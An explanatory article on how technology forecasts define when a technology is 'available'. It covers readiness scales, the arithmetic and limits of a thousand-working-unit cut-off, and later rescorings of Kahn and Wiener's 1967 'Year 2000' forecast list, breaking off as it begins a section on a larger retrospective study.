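# When does a technology count as available? Thresholds in technology forecasting

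## What a forecast means by "available"

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US National Research Council report, defines technology forecasting as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. It adapts a 1969 definition by Joseph Martino, partly to include diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users. The field therefore covers both when someone first makes a technology work and when people generally have it, and in everyday speech "available by" can refer to either.

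Two forecasters can agree on how a technology will develop but give different dates for when it will be available, because they define "available" differently. For example, both might give even odds that an imaginary household machine for turning waste plastic into new objects will have its process demonstrated in a laboratory by 2028, run as a full prototype by 2030, have its first buyer by 2033, reach a thousand machines in use by 2036, and be owned by a tenth of households by 2045. One says the machine will be available in 2030 because she means the first prototype, while the other says 2045 because he means ordinary use. New evidence about plastic or machinery would not close this 15-year gap.

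### The stages a threshold can pick

The two forecasters differ over the availability threshold, the stated condition a technology must meet to count as available. Forecasters can set this threshold at any of roughly six stages.

| Stage | What must be true | Even-odds date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with physics | No known physical law rules the technology out | None; already true |
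| Laboratory demonstration | The central effect works under controlled conditions | 2028 |
| Prototype | A complete machine does the job in its developer's hands | 2030 |
| First sale | An outside customer pays for one | 2033 |
| Number of working units | A stated count is in use, for instance a thousand | 2036 |
| Adoption share | A stated fraction of a market or population uses the technology | 2045 |

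Consistency with physics is the only stage without a date. A design that is consistent with the known laws of physics was just as consistent with them a century ago. The later stages are events, though they need not happen in this order. A customer can pay for a machine that never works properly, and a technology can spread widely without any sale if its makers give it away.

A working unit is a single example of a technology that does its job in ordinary use for someone other than its developer. The definition excludes staged demonstrations and machines that run only with their inventors present. Unlike an adoption share, a count of working units does not take into account how many people might want one.

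### Threshold, horizon and probability

A forecast consists of a threshold, a horizon (the last date the forecast covers), and a probability. If T is the day the technology meets the threshold and H is the horizon, the forecast is a value for P(T ≤ H), the probability that T falls no later than H. T depends on the threshold, so two probabilities for the same technology are comparable only if they use the same threshold. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their forecasts later also write down a resolution criterion, the rule for judging whether the forecast came true.

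Forecasts often omit one or another of these parts. The National Research Council treats framing the problem as the first step of any forecast, and gives as its example a 1964 RAND survey that asked experts for breakthroughs they thought urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The question set a horizon but left each expert to decide alone what "feasible" required. Probability is the easiest part to omit. The definition of a forecast in *Technological forecasting* makes it optional, but a reader who has only a date cannot tell whether the forecaster is confident or guessing.

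The labels "present", "probable" and "possible" can summarize a forecast, provided that the forecaster has specified the availability threshold and the horizon. A present technology has met the threshold by the day of the forecast. A probable technology is more likely than not, in the forecaster's judgment, to meet it by the horizon. A possible technology breaks no known physical law, but the forecaster judges it less likely than not to meet the threshold by the horizon. Usage varies, so these are working definitions. In ordinary English whatever is probable is also possible, but here no technology can have both labels at once.

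The plastic recycler is probable by 2035 if the threshold is a first sale, and possible if the threshold is a thousand working units. By 2040 it is probable under either threshold, even though neither forecaster has changed their mind about the machine.

"Present" describes the state of the world, while "probable" and "possible" express a judgement about it. Once somebody has fixed the threshold, anyone with access to the facts can check a claim of "present" by counting the units, though the facts may be hard to get, as with a secret military system. Two people with the same threshold and horizon can reasonably disagree about whether a technology is "probable" or only "possible", and a single outcome does not prove either of them wrong. Even a forecaster who gives well-founded chances of 70% should expect three in ten of those technologies to miss the date. These two labels are also coarse.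 "Possible" can mean a chance of 49% or one in a million, so a careful forecaster puts the number next to the word.

Futures studies has an older vocabulary that uses some of the same words. The futures cone is a diagram in which time runs from left to right and a cone widens from the present. The widest cone holds possible futures, narrower cones inside it hold plausible and probable ones, and another region marks preferable futures, which are those somebody wants. Norman Henchey distinguished the four classes in 1978, Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew them as a cone in 1994, and Joseph Voros's version from the early 2000s made the diagram widely known. The cone usually depicts the future of a society or an organisation and sets no threshold for any particular machine. "Plausible" has no counterpart among the three labels, because it means roughly that present knowledge allows a future,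 without giving a number. "Preferable" expresses a value, which is not part of a forecast of availability.

### Technology readiness levels

For the stages before the first sale engineers have a more exact vocabulary. Stan Sadin of NASA developed the technology readiness level (TRL) in 1974, according to ARENA's *Technology and commercial readiness tools*, a guide for applicants to the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA). The scale had seven levels at first and has had nine since the 1990s. It then spread well beyond NASA. A list of guidance documents in NASA (2023) has the US Department of Defense in 2003, the Department of Energy in 2004 and the European Space Agency in 2008, with a new guide from NASA itself in 2020. Bolcar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan*, apply the 2020 definitions to a planned space telescope. In condensed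 form they are:

| TRL | What the developer has shown | Hardware behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in published observations | None |
| 2 | A concept or application, with a case for its feasibility and benefit | None |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis or experiment | None, or a crude breadboard |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | Breadboard |
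| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | Brassboard with realistic supporting parts |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system or a subsystem works in a relevant environment | High-fidelity prototype |
| 7 | A system prototype works in the real operating environment | High-fidelity prototype or engineering unit |
| 8 | The actual system passes its qualification tests | Final product |
| 9 | The actual system succeeds in real operations | Final product, in service |

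A breadboard is a bench assembly that performs the function of the final article without its shape or size, and a brassboard comes close to that shape and size. A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions that matter for the test, so a spacecraft part need not go to space before level 7.

The same level can mean different things at different organisations. ARENA's *Research, Development & Commercialisation (RDC) Program* (2025), a set of funding guidelines, uses the Department of Energy's version of the scale, whose examples come from hazardous waste treatment. In that version, a full-scale prototype can reach level 7 on simulated waste, and level 9 means running the real system on the full range of real waste. The scale in *TRL Definition*, from the Malaysian oil company PETRONAS, starts at 0, and its level 1 includes the formulated concept that NASA puts at level 2. Funders also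 set different minimum levels for eligibility. ARENA's 2025 guidelines exclude only level 1 research, while an earlier set excluded everything up to level 3.

The larger difficulty for a forecaster is that the scale doesn't cover how many units exist, what one costs, or who can get one. A single successful example is enough for level 9, which suits an agency that wants one telescope but is less useful to a buyer. A developer can even reach level 9 with a machine that nobody else can use, which would not count as a working unit as defined above. "TRL 9 by 2035" is therefore a clear threshold, but it is much closer to the prototype than to ordinary use.

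### The Commercial Readiness Index

ARENA built a second scale because it ran into this gap itself. IEA RETD TCP's *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017), which the consultancy Carbon Trust wrote for an international programme on renewable energy, tells the history. ARENA's predecessor had used TRLs to choose projects, and found that the levels did not capture what matters once a technology has entered the demonstration phase. The resulting Commercial Readiness Index (CRI) has six levels:

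1. a hypothetical commercial proposition
2. a small-scale commercial trial
3. commercial scale-up
4. multiple commercial applications
5. market competition that drives widespread deployment
6. a "bankable asset class", meaning that the technology has become a standard investment with few risks of its own

The overall level is based on eight indicators, which assessors score separately from 1 to 6. They include costs, the regulatory environment, stakeholder acceptance, and supply chain and skills. The separate scores matter because one weak indicator can hold back the rest. For example, a technology that scores 5 for technical performance but 2 for supply chain and skills will not reach significant deployment. At level 4 of the cost indicator, the main cost elements of projects are public knowledge. At level 5, buyers face a clear and attractive price, backed by data from actual projects.

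Solar power in Germany shows how far a technology can still rise on the index after it works. IEA RETD TCP rated it 2.5 in 1998 and close to level 6 in 2017. An early subsidy scheme for 1,000 roofs was too small to move any of the indicators significantly, but its 1998 successor, which offered soft loans for 100,000 roofs, did move them, as did a 2004 reform of the guaranteed tariffs. Whether a 1990 forecast of "available" solar power was right, or wrong by many years, would depend on which of these points the forecaster meant.

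The index only partly fills the gap. It covers price and, to some degree, who can get the technology, but its levels don't specify numbers of units. Assessors have to decide how many units count as "small-scale", "multiple" or "widespread". IEA RETD TCP found that different people can score the same technology differently, that the index leaves out enabling infrastructure and political support, and that it blurs the differences between markets such as rooftop panels and large solar plants. The index is also less well established than the TRL scale, and the European Science-Media Hub's *Technological and commercial readiness* notes that several versions of it exist.

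The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* adds 17 dimensions of commercial risk, including whether a product does what the market needs at a price customers will pay. Numerical thresholds are rarer, but the *Technology Readiness Canvas*, a planning sheet from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists "> 50 clients" as a milestone alongside international certification. Fifty is no less arbitrary than "multiple", but two people who count clients will agree on whether the threshold has been met.

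### NASA's rule for new, engineering and heritage technology

The plan for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, NASA's next large space telescope, uses a different kind of written rule. The rule sorts technologies by how far a proposed use departs from what people have already done. The telescope's hardest task is to photograph Earth-like planets beside far brighter stars, and its planners need to know which parts they can take as given. Bolcar and colleagues follow a flow chart from NASA's 2020 guide with three outcomes.

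A technology is new if its application is novel or goes beyond demonstrated capability in performance, function, fit, form or integration with other parts. It counts as engineering if its development needs only existing, well-understood components and processes, used within their design intention or demonstrated capability. Heritage is the strictest class. The technology must have already worked in operation, its fit, form, function and manufacturing process must be unchanged, and the new environment must be no harsher than the one it originally qualified for.

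Heritage is the closest of the three to a present technology, but a technology counts as heritage only for a particular use. A detector that has flown for years stops being heritage when its maker changes the production process or when a mission sends it somewhere colder than it was qualified for. The plan also lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as a technology gap, although people use both every day, because it sorts technologies by what the telescope would need. A forecaster who calls a technology present likewise has to say what use it is present for.

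The classes do not match readiness levels either. The plan classes 15 of its 23 gaps as technology and 8 as engineering. The software that extracts a planet's signal after an observation counts as engineering at an estimated TRL of 3 to 4, whereas the ultra-stable mirrors count as new technology at 4 to 5. A part can have a low level because nobody has yet done some fairly predictable work, while a part with a higher level can still be beyond anything engineers have demonstrated. That difference may matter more than the level to anyone estimating a date.

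Under the plan, technologies should reach TRL 5 by the Mission Concept Review, due at the end of the decade, and TRL 6 by the later Preliminary Design Review. Each target has a threshold and a horizon but no probability, so it expresses NASA's intention without estimating the chance of success. Bolcar and colleagues also concede that the range from new technology to heritage is continuous and that deciding where a gap belongs on it will always take some judgement. They still want clear definitions so that successive assessments of progress can be compared.

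## The thousand-unit cut-off: its reasons, arithmetic and limits

A technology can be defined as "available" once there are at least a thousand working units. The labels "present", "probable" and "possible" then all refer to that count. No published forecast appears to combine this cut-off with these three labels, so the convention has no author to credit, much like the 50 clients on TNO's planning sheet. Whether to adopt it depends on what a thousand units show that one does not, and on how often the rule gives an answer that hardly anyone would accept.

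### Why ask for a number

A single machine can work because its inventors tuned it by hand, picked a good day or repaired it overnight, but they cannot do that for a thousand machines in ordinary use. A thousand units also imply that somebody can make the machine repeatedly and, usually, that several customers wanted it. *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2014) notes that makers of compact fluorescent lamps and mobile phones needed solid prospects of demand for the first thousand units before they began manufacturing.

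According to the same report, a first working example is a poor marker of availability because many technical trade-offs may remain unsolved after a few demonstration units, and a one-off application may lead nowhere for a long time. Inventors demonstrated electricity from wind in the late nineteenth century, but Bento and Wilson find only isolated applications until regular sales of modern turbines began in Denmark in the 1970s. Someone who predicted in 1880 that wind power would arrive by 1900 would have been right about the first machine but more than seventy years early about regular production. Even the step from invention to first production or market introduction took an average of 28.5 years across 13 technologies in the report, with a median of 21.

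A count is also fairly easy to verify from sales records, registers and site visits. The "sales take-off", which marketing researchers use to mark the start of wide diffusion, is harder to check. Schmidt (2021), in *Looking ahead!*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adopts Golder and Tellis's definition of take-off as the "first dramatic and sustained increase in product category sales". This follows the market more closely than a round number does, but two readers of the same sales chart can disagree about whether an increase is "dramatic", and nobody can confirm that it is "sustained" until some years have passed. Take-off can also come long after commercialization. Agarwal and Bayus, whom Bento and Wilson cite, found that the gap averaged 14 years for 30 product innovations in the United States.

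Counting still requires deciding what one unit is. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, separates the wind turbine from the wind farm, the wind industry and the electricity system. A thousand turbines might stand in only twenty farms, so a forecast of "a thousand wind installations" could be true or false depending on whether the forecaster meant turbines or farms.

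### How far the number moves the date

If the number of working units doubles at a steady pace, the time to a threshold is

t = d × log₂(N / N₀),

where d is the doubling time, N₀ the number of units today and N the threshold. Going from 1 unit to 1,000 takes about 10 doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further factor of ten takes another 3.3. The table applies the formula to a technology with 40 working units.

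| Threshold | Doublings needed | Years, if units double every 9 months | Years, if units double every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 100,000 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 16.9 |

The time between reaching two thresholds depends only on their ratio and the doubling time. Forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of ten will give dates 2.5 years apart for the faster technology and 5 years apart for the slower one. An error in the starting count matters less. For example, if only 20 of the 40 machines work, every date will be one doubling time later.

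The choice of threshold can also change the label. If the horizon is five years away, the technology reaches 1,000 units in time if its doubling time is below about 13 months, and 10,000 if it is below about 7.5 months. A forecaster whose middle estimate of the doubling time is 9 months should call the technology probable at the lower threshold and only possible at the higher one.

Steady doubling cannot last, and the formula is too optimistic when the market is small. Wilson fits the growth of energy technologies with a logistic curve,

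y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

in which K is the level at which growth stops, b sets the steepness and t₀ is the moment when y reaches half of K. Far below K the curve is almost exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/b. Near K it flattens. With 40 units today and an early doubling time of 9 months, a market that will eventually hold 2,000 units reaches 1,000 in 4.2 years, not 3.5. If the market will hold only 1,100, the wait is 6.0 years, and if it will hold 900 the technology never qualifies, however well it works.

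### What a thousand units show about reliability

Suppose that each of n units either gets through a trial period or fails, independently of the others and with the same failure rate p. The chance that all n succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher p would make that result even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

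| Units tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A machine that fails 19 times in 20 could still pass a single demonstration. From a hundred units upwards, the upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, so testing ten times as many units makes the bound ten times smaller. A large fleet still gives a useful bound when some units fail. With ten failures in a thousand, the upper bound is about 1.7%. The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. Buyers of washing machines would be content with a failure rate of 0.3% a year, but an airliner that crashed on 0.3% of its flights would last only about 330 flights on average.

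The weak point is the assumption that the units are independent. Units of one design share the same drawings, often the same suppliers and sometimes the same batch of a faulty part. If the design has a hidden flaw, all of them have it. A correction that survey statisticians use for correlated observations gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If ρ is the correlation between any two units, n units carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand units count for about 91, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. With a correlation of 0.1, they count for about ten, and the bound is back at 26%. Adding more units of the same design hardly helps after that, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

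Some flaws also need time to appear. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954 because of metal fatigue in the pressure cabin. Fatigue builds up in each aircraft as it flies, so a thousand new Comets with a few flights each would have looked sound. A count is therefore better evidence of reliability if the units have been in use for a stated period, in different places and preferably in more than one design.

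### How many units energy technologies needed

Historical research gives some idea of whether anything changes at around a thousand units. The formative phase is the early commercial period in which makers try out many versions, users report faults, and suppliers and regulations adapt. Wilson measures it from the first commercial installation until new units reach 10% of the largest size the technology's units eventually reach. The counts below are for each technology's initial market, which is Denmark for wind and the OECD countries (broadly, the industrialized ones) for the rest. The last column is calculated from Wilson's figures, assuming steady growth from a single unit.

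| Technology | Length of formative phase | Units built during it | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro power | 40 years | 3,500 | 3.4 years |
| Wind power | 15 years, from the 1970s | more than 1,400 | at most 1.4 years |
| Coal power | 50 years | more than 775 | at most 5.2 years |
| Natural gas power | 50 years | more than 400 | at most 5.8 years |
| Nuclear power | 10 years | 25 | 2.2 years |

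The range of 25 to 3,500 includes a thousand but gives no reason to prefer it to other values in the range. The rule would also give some odd dates. For example, the industrialized countries may not have had a thousand coal-fired turbine units until the middle of the twentieth century, some seventy years after Edison's first power stations. Most of these technologies took far longer to double than the 9 or 18 months in the earlier example. With a doubling time of five years, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the date almost 17 years later.

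The research supports requiring many units, but not any particular number. Wilson says the usual sequence is "building many before building big". Danish firms worked on small turbines for about two decades before the capacity of the largest Vestas model rose from 0.7 to 3 megawatts between 1997 and 2002. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands pursued large turbines early and failed to build an enduring industry at that time. Nuclear power is the exception among the five. Its largest units grew five-fold in the decade after the first 50-megawatt commercial reactor of 1956, and Wilson regards this haste as one cause of the complexity and rising costs that later held the industry back. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of histories, and reactors differ from turbines in many other ways.

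Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, instead end the formative phase when 2.5% of the potential market has adopted the technology. They date its start from the first sale that leads to a continuing series. The 2.5% comes from Everett Rogers's theory of diffusion, where it is the share of "innovators", the buyers most willing to take a risk. On this definition, the formative phases of 16 energy technologies lasted 22 years on average, from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, a refinery process, to 85 for stationary steam engines. With the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end, the average rises to 75 years.

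Their data show the same technologies passing several thresholds:

| Technology | Start of continuing sales | 2.5% of potential market | 10% of eventual number of units | 10% of eventual total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (United States) | 1888 | 1911 | 1937 | 1955 |
| Washing machines (United States) | 1908 | 1923 | 1951 | 1962 |
| Coal power (OECD) | 1908 | 1917 | 1938 | 1957 |
| Nuclear power (OECD) | 1954 | 1967 | 1966 | 1973 |
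| Wind power (Denmark) | 1977 | 1992 | 1985 | 1991 |
| Mobile phones (Scandinavia and Japan) | 1979 | 1993 | 2001 | 2001 |

The choice among the last three columns moves the date by 44 years for American cars and by eight years for mobile phones. It can also change the order of the dates. Denmark had a tenth of its eventual number of turbines seven years before wind reached 2.5% of the country's electricity market, because the early turbines were small. Published dates for the same threshold also differ. Wilson has coal units reaching 10% of their maximum size in 1950, while Bento and Wilson have 1928. For wind, they give 1987 and 1999 respectively.

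A forecaster could not have used the two 10% columns at the time, since nobody knows a technology's eventual total until its growth is nearly over. The 2.5% threshold requires only an estimate of the potential market, but that estimate is still a matter of judgement. Bento and Wilson use the number of households for cars and the sales of all light bulbs for fluorescent lamps. A fixed count such as a thousand avoids this problem, which is an advantage in a forecast because the resolution criterion has to be clear in advance.

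A forecaster also can't safely assume that modern technologies will get through the phase faster. Bento and Wilson find no clear trend towards shorter phases. Ready substitutes, which fit into existing infrastructure and habits, took 17 years on average, against 31 for technologies that needed new ones, but the sample is small and the difference passes only a very lenient statistical test. Jet aircraft, nuclear power and catalytic cracking were all quick, which Bento and Wilson link to the Second World War, when demand was strong and military customers cared little about price. *Time to get ready*, a 2018 follow-up by Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon, uses hazard models. These estimate how likely something is to happen in a given year if it has not happened yet, which is close to what a forecaster of availability wants to know.

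### Reactors, Concorde and software

Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample to the thousand-unit rule. A little over 400 power reactors operate worldwide, and fewer than a thousand have ever supplied a grid, so the rule would not yet count nuclear power as a present technology. Yet France gets about two thirds of its electricity from fewer than 60 reactors. Including the reactors in submarines and research laboratories would raise the count, but whether nuclear electricity is available doesn't depend on them.

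Concorde misses the cut-off by a wider margin. Its makers built only 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and 14 of them flew for airlines. Yet between 1976 and 2003 anyone with enough money could buy a ticket and cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Supersonic travel was therefore available to passengers, but the case that it was available to airlines is weaker, because only British Airways and Air France ever operated Concorde and production ended after those 20 aircraft.

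With software the rule fails in the opposite direction. A developer can make a thousand copies in a day at almost no cost, so reaching the threshold is no evidence of repeatable manufacture. It is also little evidence of reliability, because every copy will usually fail in the same way when given the same input on the same kind of computer. Small, cheap goods present nearly the same problem. Bento and Wilson record 100,000 compact fluorescent lamps at the start of continuing sales in 1980, a hundred times the threshold, although the lamps took until 2000 to reach 2.5% of their potential market. Their starting figure for motorcycles, in 1900, is 1,330.

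A thousand units is therefore a sensible cut-off for mid-sized, moderately priced machines, such as delivery robots, small wind turbines or the household plastic recycler. It is too high for power stations and airliners and too low for light bulbs.

### Adjusting the threshold

The obvious fix is to scale the threshold to the size of the unit. For energy technologies, a forecaster can set it in megawatts, which Wilson uses to compare technologies from refineries to light bulbs. About 330 wind turbines of 3 megawatts each would meet a threshold of 1,000 megawatts, but so would a single large reactor, and the forecaster would then be relying on one example. It would be better to require both a total capacity and a minimum number of units, perhaps ten for a power station. Ten units provide weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand, since even if none fails, the upper bound on the failure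 rate is 26%. Long service partly makes up for this, and there may never be more than a few dozen of the largest machines to observe. One US rule for energy technologies requires as few as three commercial projects.

A threshold can also be set as a share of the market. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has set some of his thresholds as a share of all cars on the road. A share treats light bulbs and airliners more evenly than a count does. But it again raises the question of what the potential market is, and it can fall while the number of units rises if the market grows faster.

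For software, and for any machine that serves many people at once, it makes more sense to count users or sites. Concorde's 14 aircraft, for example, carried well over a million passengers. A program could qualify once a thousand separate organizations had used it for their own work for at least three months. Making a thousand copies would not be enough. Counting sites is better when one customer might buy every unit, since a thousand robots in a single warehouse show only that the robots suit that warehouse. The forecast should also name a territory. Wilson finds that energy technologies tend to spread faster in later markets than in their first one, so a date forecast for Denmark does not apply to the whole world.

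A forecaster can avoid having to defend a single threshold by giving even-odds dates for several, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 working units. Readers can then use the threshold that fits their purpose, since an investor in the first factory and a hospital that wants a proven product need different ones. Having several dates also lets readers check the forecast for consistency, because the probability of reaching 10,000 units by a given date cannot be higher than the probability of reaching 1,000. If the dates imply that the number of units will double every four months, when it has so far doubled every two years, the forecaster has to explain why growth should speed up.

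### Which units to count

"A thousand working units" can mean the stock, which is the number in working order on one day, or the cumulative count, which is the number ever put to use. The two are close while growth is fast. If the number of units doubles every d years and each unit lasts L years, the stock is a fraction 1 − 2^(−L/d) of the cumulative count. For machines that last three years and whose number doubles every 18 months, the fraction is 75%, and the stock reaches any threshold about seven months after the cumulative count does.

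The cumulative count and the stock in use diverge when growth stops. A factory that makes 200 machines a year, each lasting four years, reaches a cumulative thousand in its fifth year, but the stock stays at 800. Concorde's cumulative count is still 14, though its stock has been zero since 2003. A technology can therefore stop being present if the threshold refers to the stock, but not if it refers to the cumulative count. The stock is the better measure of what people can use now, while the cumulative count better reflects how much experience makers have gained and is usually easier to find, since manufacturers publish deliveries more often than scrappage.

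Either count is open to abuse once money or reputation depends on it. A company close to its promised date could give away a few hundred machines, or a government could pay for a thousand installations. Even an honest programme can make the count misleading. Germany's early subsidy scheme for 1,000 solar roofs was large enough to satisfy a thousand-unit rule by itself, but too small to bring solar power much closer to commercial readiness. The requirement that a unit do its job in ordinary use for an outsider excludes machines that sit in a warehouse, but not machines whose owners use them only because they were free.

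A resolution criterion can deal with most of these problems by adding conditions, such as requiring that each unit has been in use for a year, that no single buyer accounts for more than a tenth of the units, and that customers paid most of the price themselves. Repeat orders are especially good evidence because the customer already knows how the machine performs. But each condition requires more information to verify, and excluding subsidized units would disqualify technologies that plainly exist, including much of the world's early wind and solar power. A forecaster who mainly wants to know whether a machine works can count subsidized units as long as they have been in use for a year, but one who wants to know whether people will buy it has to check who paid.

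## The Year 2000 list: scoring forecasts that set no threshold

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book about the next 33 years that includes one of the most closely examined lists of technology forecasts. Kahn, a physicist known for his work on nuclear strategy, directed the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre in New York where Wiener, a sociologist, also worked. According to a Time review from the period, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, the institute's clients included the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission.

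Kahn and Wiener sorted technologies into three lists by how likely they thought each was to succeed by 2000. Luke Muehlhauser re-examined the longest list for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), which also quotes Kahn and Wiener's descriptions of the other two. The table follows his evaluation and adds the nearest of the three labels.

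| List | Entries | Kahn and Wiener's view | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" innovations | 100 | They agreed with "about 90-95 per cent" of estimates that gave each a great likelihood | Probable |
| "Less likely but important possibilities" | 25 | "Even money bets, give or take a factor of five" | Probable or possible |
| "Radical possibilities" | 10 | They expected none by 2000, "or perhaps ever" | Possible at most |

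Even money means odds of 1:1, so a factor of five either way gives odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The 25 "less likely" entries therefore fall on both sides of the 50% line between possible and probable. All three lists have a horizon and a rough probability, but no availability threshold.

### What the hundred entries leave open

Kahn and Wiener (1967) also published the hundred entries in an article in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, and explained how they chose them. Each entry had to be important enough to make a significant difference by itself. It could qualify by being spectacular (crossing an ocean by rocket in half an hour), by being everywhere (paper clothes), or by mattering a great deal to a few people (a convenient artificial kidney). Paper clothes would presumably need millions of wearers to meet this test of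 importance, while a single rocket service might be enough, but Kahn and Wiener give no number for either.

Some entries imply a stage of availability. "Capability to choose the sex of unborn children" seems to require only that the method work, "commercial extraction of oil from shale" requires a sale, and "pervasive business use of computers" requires something like an adoption share. Only two entries include a price, less than $20 for a television and less than a cent a page for copies. Twenty-one begin with "new", including "new techniques in adult education", which almost any change in teaching would satisfy. A single word can also change the threshold. Entry 70 in the article is "simple inexpensive video recording and playing", but Rantanen (2007), who drew up a similar list for 2007 to 2040, quotes the book's version as "home video recording". Use in a television studio could satisfy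 the article's wording but not the book's.

The verdicts on four of the entries, as of the end of 2000, show how much depends on the threshold:

| Entry | Does a working example exist? | Is it in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| 54. Automated grocery and department stores | Yes. The Keedoozle, a grocery in Memphis, opened in 1937 and assembled orders by machine | No |
| 99. Artificial moons to light large areas at night | Yes, briefly. A Russian mirror in orbit swept a patch of light across Europe in 1993 | No |
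| 53. Permanent inhabited undersea installations | Arguably. Crews lived in the Aquarius laboratory off Florida, usually for about ten days at a time | No |
| 81. Personal pagers and pocket phones | Yes | Yes, with hundreds of millions of users |

Kahn and Wiener were right about three or four of these if one working example is enough, but about only one if the technology must be in ordinary use. The economist John Kay had ordinary use in mind when he looked back at their forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that automated stores "are technically feasible, but we don't want them", and pointed out that nobody lights cities with artificial moons.

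The Keedoozle opened thirty years before the forecast, so Kahn and Wiener can hardly have meant that somebody would build one automated store. A reader can rule out any threshold already met by 1967, but the threshold could still be anywhere from a few dozen successful stores to most of the stores in a country.

### How later judges scored the list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge all hundred entries independently. Muehlhauser describes the method. The experts gave each entry one of five grades:

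1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized
2. "Okay", a good prediction that has materialized
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

An entry counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best-rated entries were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation (listed separately for short and long periods), the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

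The grades don't define "materialized", so each expert had to choose a threshold, and the experts differed greatly in how many entries they thought had occurred. The verdict on nuclear explosives suggests that they usually meant something like ordinary use, even though working examples existed. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, some of them for excavation.

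The averaging rule also put ambiguous entries at a disadvantage. If seven experts grade an entry "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the entry fails. If one of the seven says "Bingo" instead, the average drops to 2 and the entry passes, so the result depends partly on how impressed the experts are.

When Albright grouped the entries into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in every other field, including health, materials, transport and defence. He attributes this to trends that forecasters could extend, since computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. Lenient wording is a less likely explanation, because several computing entries require "pervasive", "widespread" or "generally available" use.

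Others have scored the same list and reached different totals. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the entries by himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Rantanen counted only about 20 of the hundred.

### How much of the gap ambiguity explains

Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected 90 to 95 successes, and got about 45. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, that 90 to 95 of the entries each had a "great likelihood", perhaps as low as 65%. Ninety entries at 65% would still produce about 58 successes. But he thinks the harsher reading is right, because Kahn and Wiener called the entries in their list of 25 "substantially less likely" than the hundred, yet their betting odds allowed for an 83% chance on some of them. Each of the hundred must then have had a chance above 83%. This inference takes a loose remark about betting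 rather literally, though the remark is the only numerical evidence of what "very likely" meant.

Hines's grades give a rough idea of how much ambiguity matters. Counting every entry he called close as a success raises the total to 74, which closes more than half of the gap to Kahn and Wiener's 90–95%. This is generous, since some of those entries may have been near misses on any reading. It still leaves 26 entries that were not close, when Kahn and Wiener's figure allows only 5 to 10 failures. Human hibernation for months or years fails under any threshold, because nobody had done it even once.

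Ambiguity can also help a forecaster. Most of the 21 entries that begin with "new" are hard to mark as failures if any novelty counts, so a stricter scorer could remove successes as easily as a lenient one could add them. Rantanen's total of 20 may partly reflect this. Ambiguity therefore makes the score uncertain in both directions and can't explain all of the overconfidence.

There are two other reasons for caution. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks this applied more to their broad scenarios than to the list. Also, nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred entries, so it is hard to know how difficult they were. The nearest comparison is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which found that less than half of the predictions Americans made in that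 period had come true or were coming true. By that standard, 45% is an ordinary result and the claimed 90% is unusually high.

### The Bryce study: rules for vague words

Open Philanthropy later paid for a larger test by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*. Mullins and her team considered 761 specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435. They dropped 12 with extreme errors and analysed the remaining 423. The subjects included population, energy and the economy, and only 128 of the forecasts were about technology.

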